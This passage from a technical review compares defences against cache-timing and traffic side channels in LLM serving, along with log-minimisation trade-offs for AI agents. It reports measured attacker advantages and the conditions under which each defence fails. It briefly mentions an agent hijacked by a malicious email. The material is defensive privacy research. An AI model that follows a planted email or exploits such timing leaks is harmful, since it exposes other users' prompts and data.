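If cache hits and misses are both held until 1.15 seconds, the observer can distinguish only the misses that take longer. If 1% of misses are that slow, the observer's advantage is 0.01, and it can guess correctly at most 50.5% of the time. Isonomy instead varies the release time at random, which gives the same protection with 12% to 17% less waiting. The guarantee depends on accurate predictions and on hits being ready before the release time.

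With several machines, the system also has to work out where the request would have gone on a miss. Servers usually send a prompt to the machine that already holds its opening text. If that machine has a two-second queue and another is idle, a miss would have gone to the idle one and finished sooner. A delay based on the wrong queue would reveal the hit. When Sun and Xiao deliberately used the wrong queue, the upper bound on the observer's advantage was 0.433, compared with 0.074 when they used the right one.

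Isonomy has a second mode that doesn't rely on predicted times. It reserves the processing slots that a miss would have used and fills them with work from other requests. Often no waiting request fits, so the server does pointless calculations instead. In one test, these made up 39% of all the tokens it processed. This mode handled only 7% to 26% more work than a system with no reuse.

The predicting mode performed much better:

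| Arrangement | Work handled when customers mostly reuse their own text | Work handled when they share documents |
|---|---|---|
| Full sharing, no protection | 100% | 100% |
| Isonomy, predicting mode | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Separate cache for each account | 94.5% | 80.2% |

Isonomy also protects requests within the same account from one another, which separate accounts don't. In tests on up to eight machines, the observer's estimated advantage was at most 0.07 (53.5% correct guesses), compared with up to 0.98 (99% correct) without protection. The tests on the longest texts are a weaker check because they used fewer probes, and noise alone could have produced an upper bound of about 0.2.

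The average wait was 0.34 seconds for hits and 0.02 seconds for misses. Customers also lose the discount on these hits, because the reply and the bill have to show the tokens as uncached. Customers who trust each other within an account can choose to share openly. The capacity figures may also be lower on a very large service. Sun and Xiao estimate that, with heavy reuse across 4,096 machines, the predicting mode would keep about 85% of the capacity of full sharing.

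Both modes assume that processing time depends on the number and arrangement of tokens, not on their content. In a mixture-of-experts model, content also affects processing time, and in one test with such a model, the observer's advantage against the slot-filling mode rose to between 0.71 and 0.87. It was at most 0.034 after the researchers accounted for content. Isonomy also works only where customers can't detect one another's load, which seems to be true of the three commercial services that Sun and Xiao measured.

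### Keeping less in the logs

By default, OpenTelemetry does not log the text of prompts, answers or tool calls, so most of the exposure comes from fields that developers turn on.

| Measure | What changes for someone who gets the log | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out arguments and results | They see tools, counts and times but no text | Evidence of what a call asked for or disclosed |
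| Restrict access | Fewer people can read it, but those who can still see everything | Quick fault-finding by any engineer |
| Shorten retention | They get fewer past runs | The means to investigate problems that come to light late |

Only the first measure has much experimental evidence behind it. That evidence comes from tests by Duan and colleagues, which didn't include an observer with labelled examples. Cutting arguments to twenty characters, as in Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment, doesn't protect as well as leaving them out.

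How much shorter retention helps depends on the kind of theft. If a firm handles 1,000 runs a day, a thief who copies a 90-day log once gets records of 90,000 runs, while a seven-day log yields 7,000. But an intruder who stays for 30 days and copies new entries as they arrive gets 37,000 from the seven-day log.

These details are also useful to people with legitimate reasons to look. A developer who wants to know why the lease agent searched for apartments needs the query. A security team trying to find an agent hijacked by a malicious email needs to see what the agent sent and to whom. Li and colleagues' tests of traffic classifiers showed that metadata is a poor substitute. An auditor may need a complete record months later because, as the Dragos experiment showed, a company may not discover a break-in on its own.

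Some of the cache defences create new records of their own. *CacheSolidarity* stores the owner of each cache entry, and SafeKV counts how many users have touched each block. KVGov includes a schedule for auditing customers who might be probing. It gives a customer whose data has value *v* to an attacker an audit probability of

*p* = max(0, 1 − λ/*v*)

where λ is a number chosen so that the probabilities add up to the available audits. With one audit and three customers worth 10, 5 and 1, λ is 3.33 and the probabilities are 67%, 33% and 0%. The attacker's best expected gain is then 3.33, compared with 6.67 if the provider picks a customer at random. In Addagada's more realistic example with ten customers, the reduction is only 12.6%. Any such audit needs a record of who sent what, so protecting customers from one another means the provider has to watch them more closely.

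Dangol runs into the same conflict, but starting from privacy. Dangol's list of privacy properties includes deniability, which means that no record can prove that a particular agent took part in an exchange. An auditor usually wants that proof. Dangol suggests signed certificates that let an agent show, without naming its partners, that it has completed a certain number of tasks, for example. These could help a stranger decide whether to trust the agent, but they wouldn't help an investigator find out what went wrong in one run.

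A reasonable compromise is to keep two logs. One holds tool names, times and outcomes for as long as auditors need them. The other holds arguments and results for a few days, and only people investigating a specific problem can read it. The operator could also store an HMAC of each argument in the long-lived log, so that an auditor with the key could later confirm whether the agent had sent a particular query. An ordinary hash would be unsafe, because a thief could hash a list of likely queries and look for matches. Anyone reading the long-lived log could still recognise recurring workflows. None of the studies described here tested an arrangement like this.

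### What kind of proof each defence has

The evidence for these defences ranges from mathematical guarantees to a single attack that did less well than before.

| Defence | Main evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate caches or secret salts | Guarantee by design | Several people use one account |
| Constant-rate cover traffic | Guarantee by design | The software's timing still varies slightly |
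| Leaving text out of a log | Guarantee by design, for the text itself | Times and counts still form a pattern |
| *CacheSolidarity* | Guarantee with two stated exceptions | The observer already knows the text |
| Isonomy | Conditional guarantee, plus measured bounds | Something unexpected affects processing time |
| SafeKV | Failure of the tested attacks | The checker misses private text |
| Padding, batching or packet injection for chat | Weaker results from the tested attacks | A better classifier |

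A defence's guarantee covers only the observations included in its model. Dangol's proof applies to runs with identical traffic, but in the live version with Oblivious HTTP, the observer still did better than chance. A cache salt works as the mathematics predicts, but a reseller that sends all its customers' requests under one identity gets one salt for all of them, so the salt doesn't isolate those customers from each other.

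A measured bound applies only to the kind of observer tested. Sun and Xiao mostly used a simple rule that compares each delay with a threshold, and a subtler method might learn more from the delays. To check this, they also tested an observer that knew Isonomy's predicted time for each request, which no customer could see. The upper bound on that observer's advantage was 0.025, so the result doesn't seem to depend on keeping the predictions secret.

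The failure of one attack is the weakest evidence that a defence works, because the next attack may be better. Dangol points to website fingerprinting, where deep-learning classifiers broke defences that researchers had thought adequate. Whisper Leak gives a similar reason for caution about padding. On a larger dataset collected from GPT-4o without padding, McDonald and Bar Or's classifiers kept improving as the training data grew, and the one based on BERT gained the most, but they tested padding with a different, simpler classifier.
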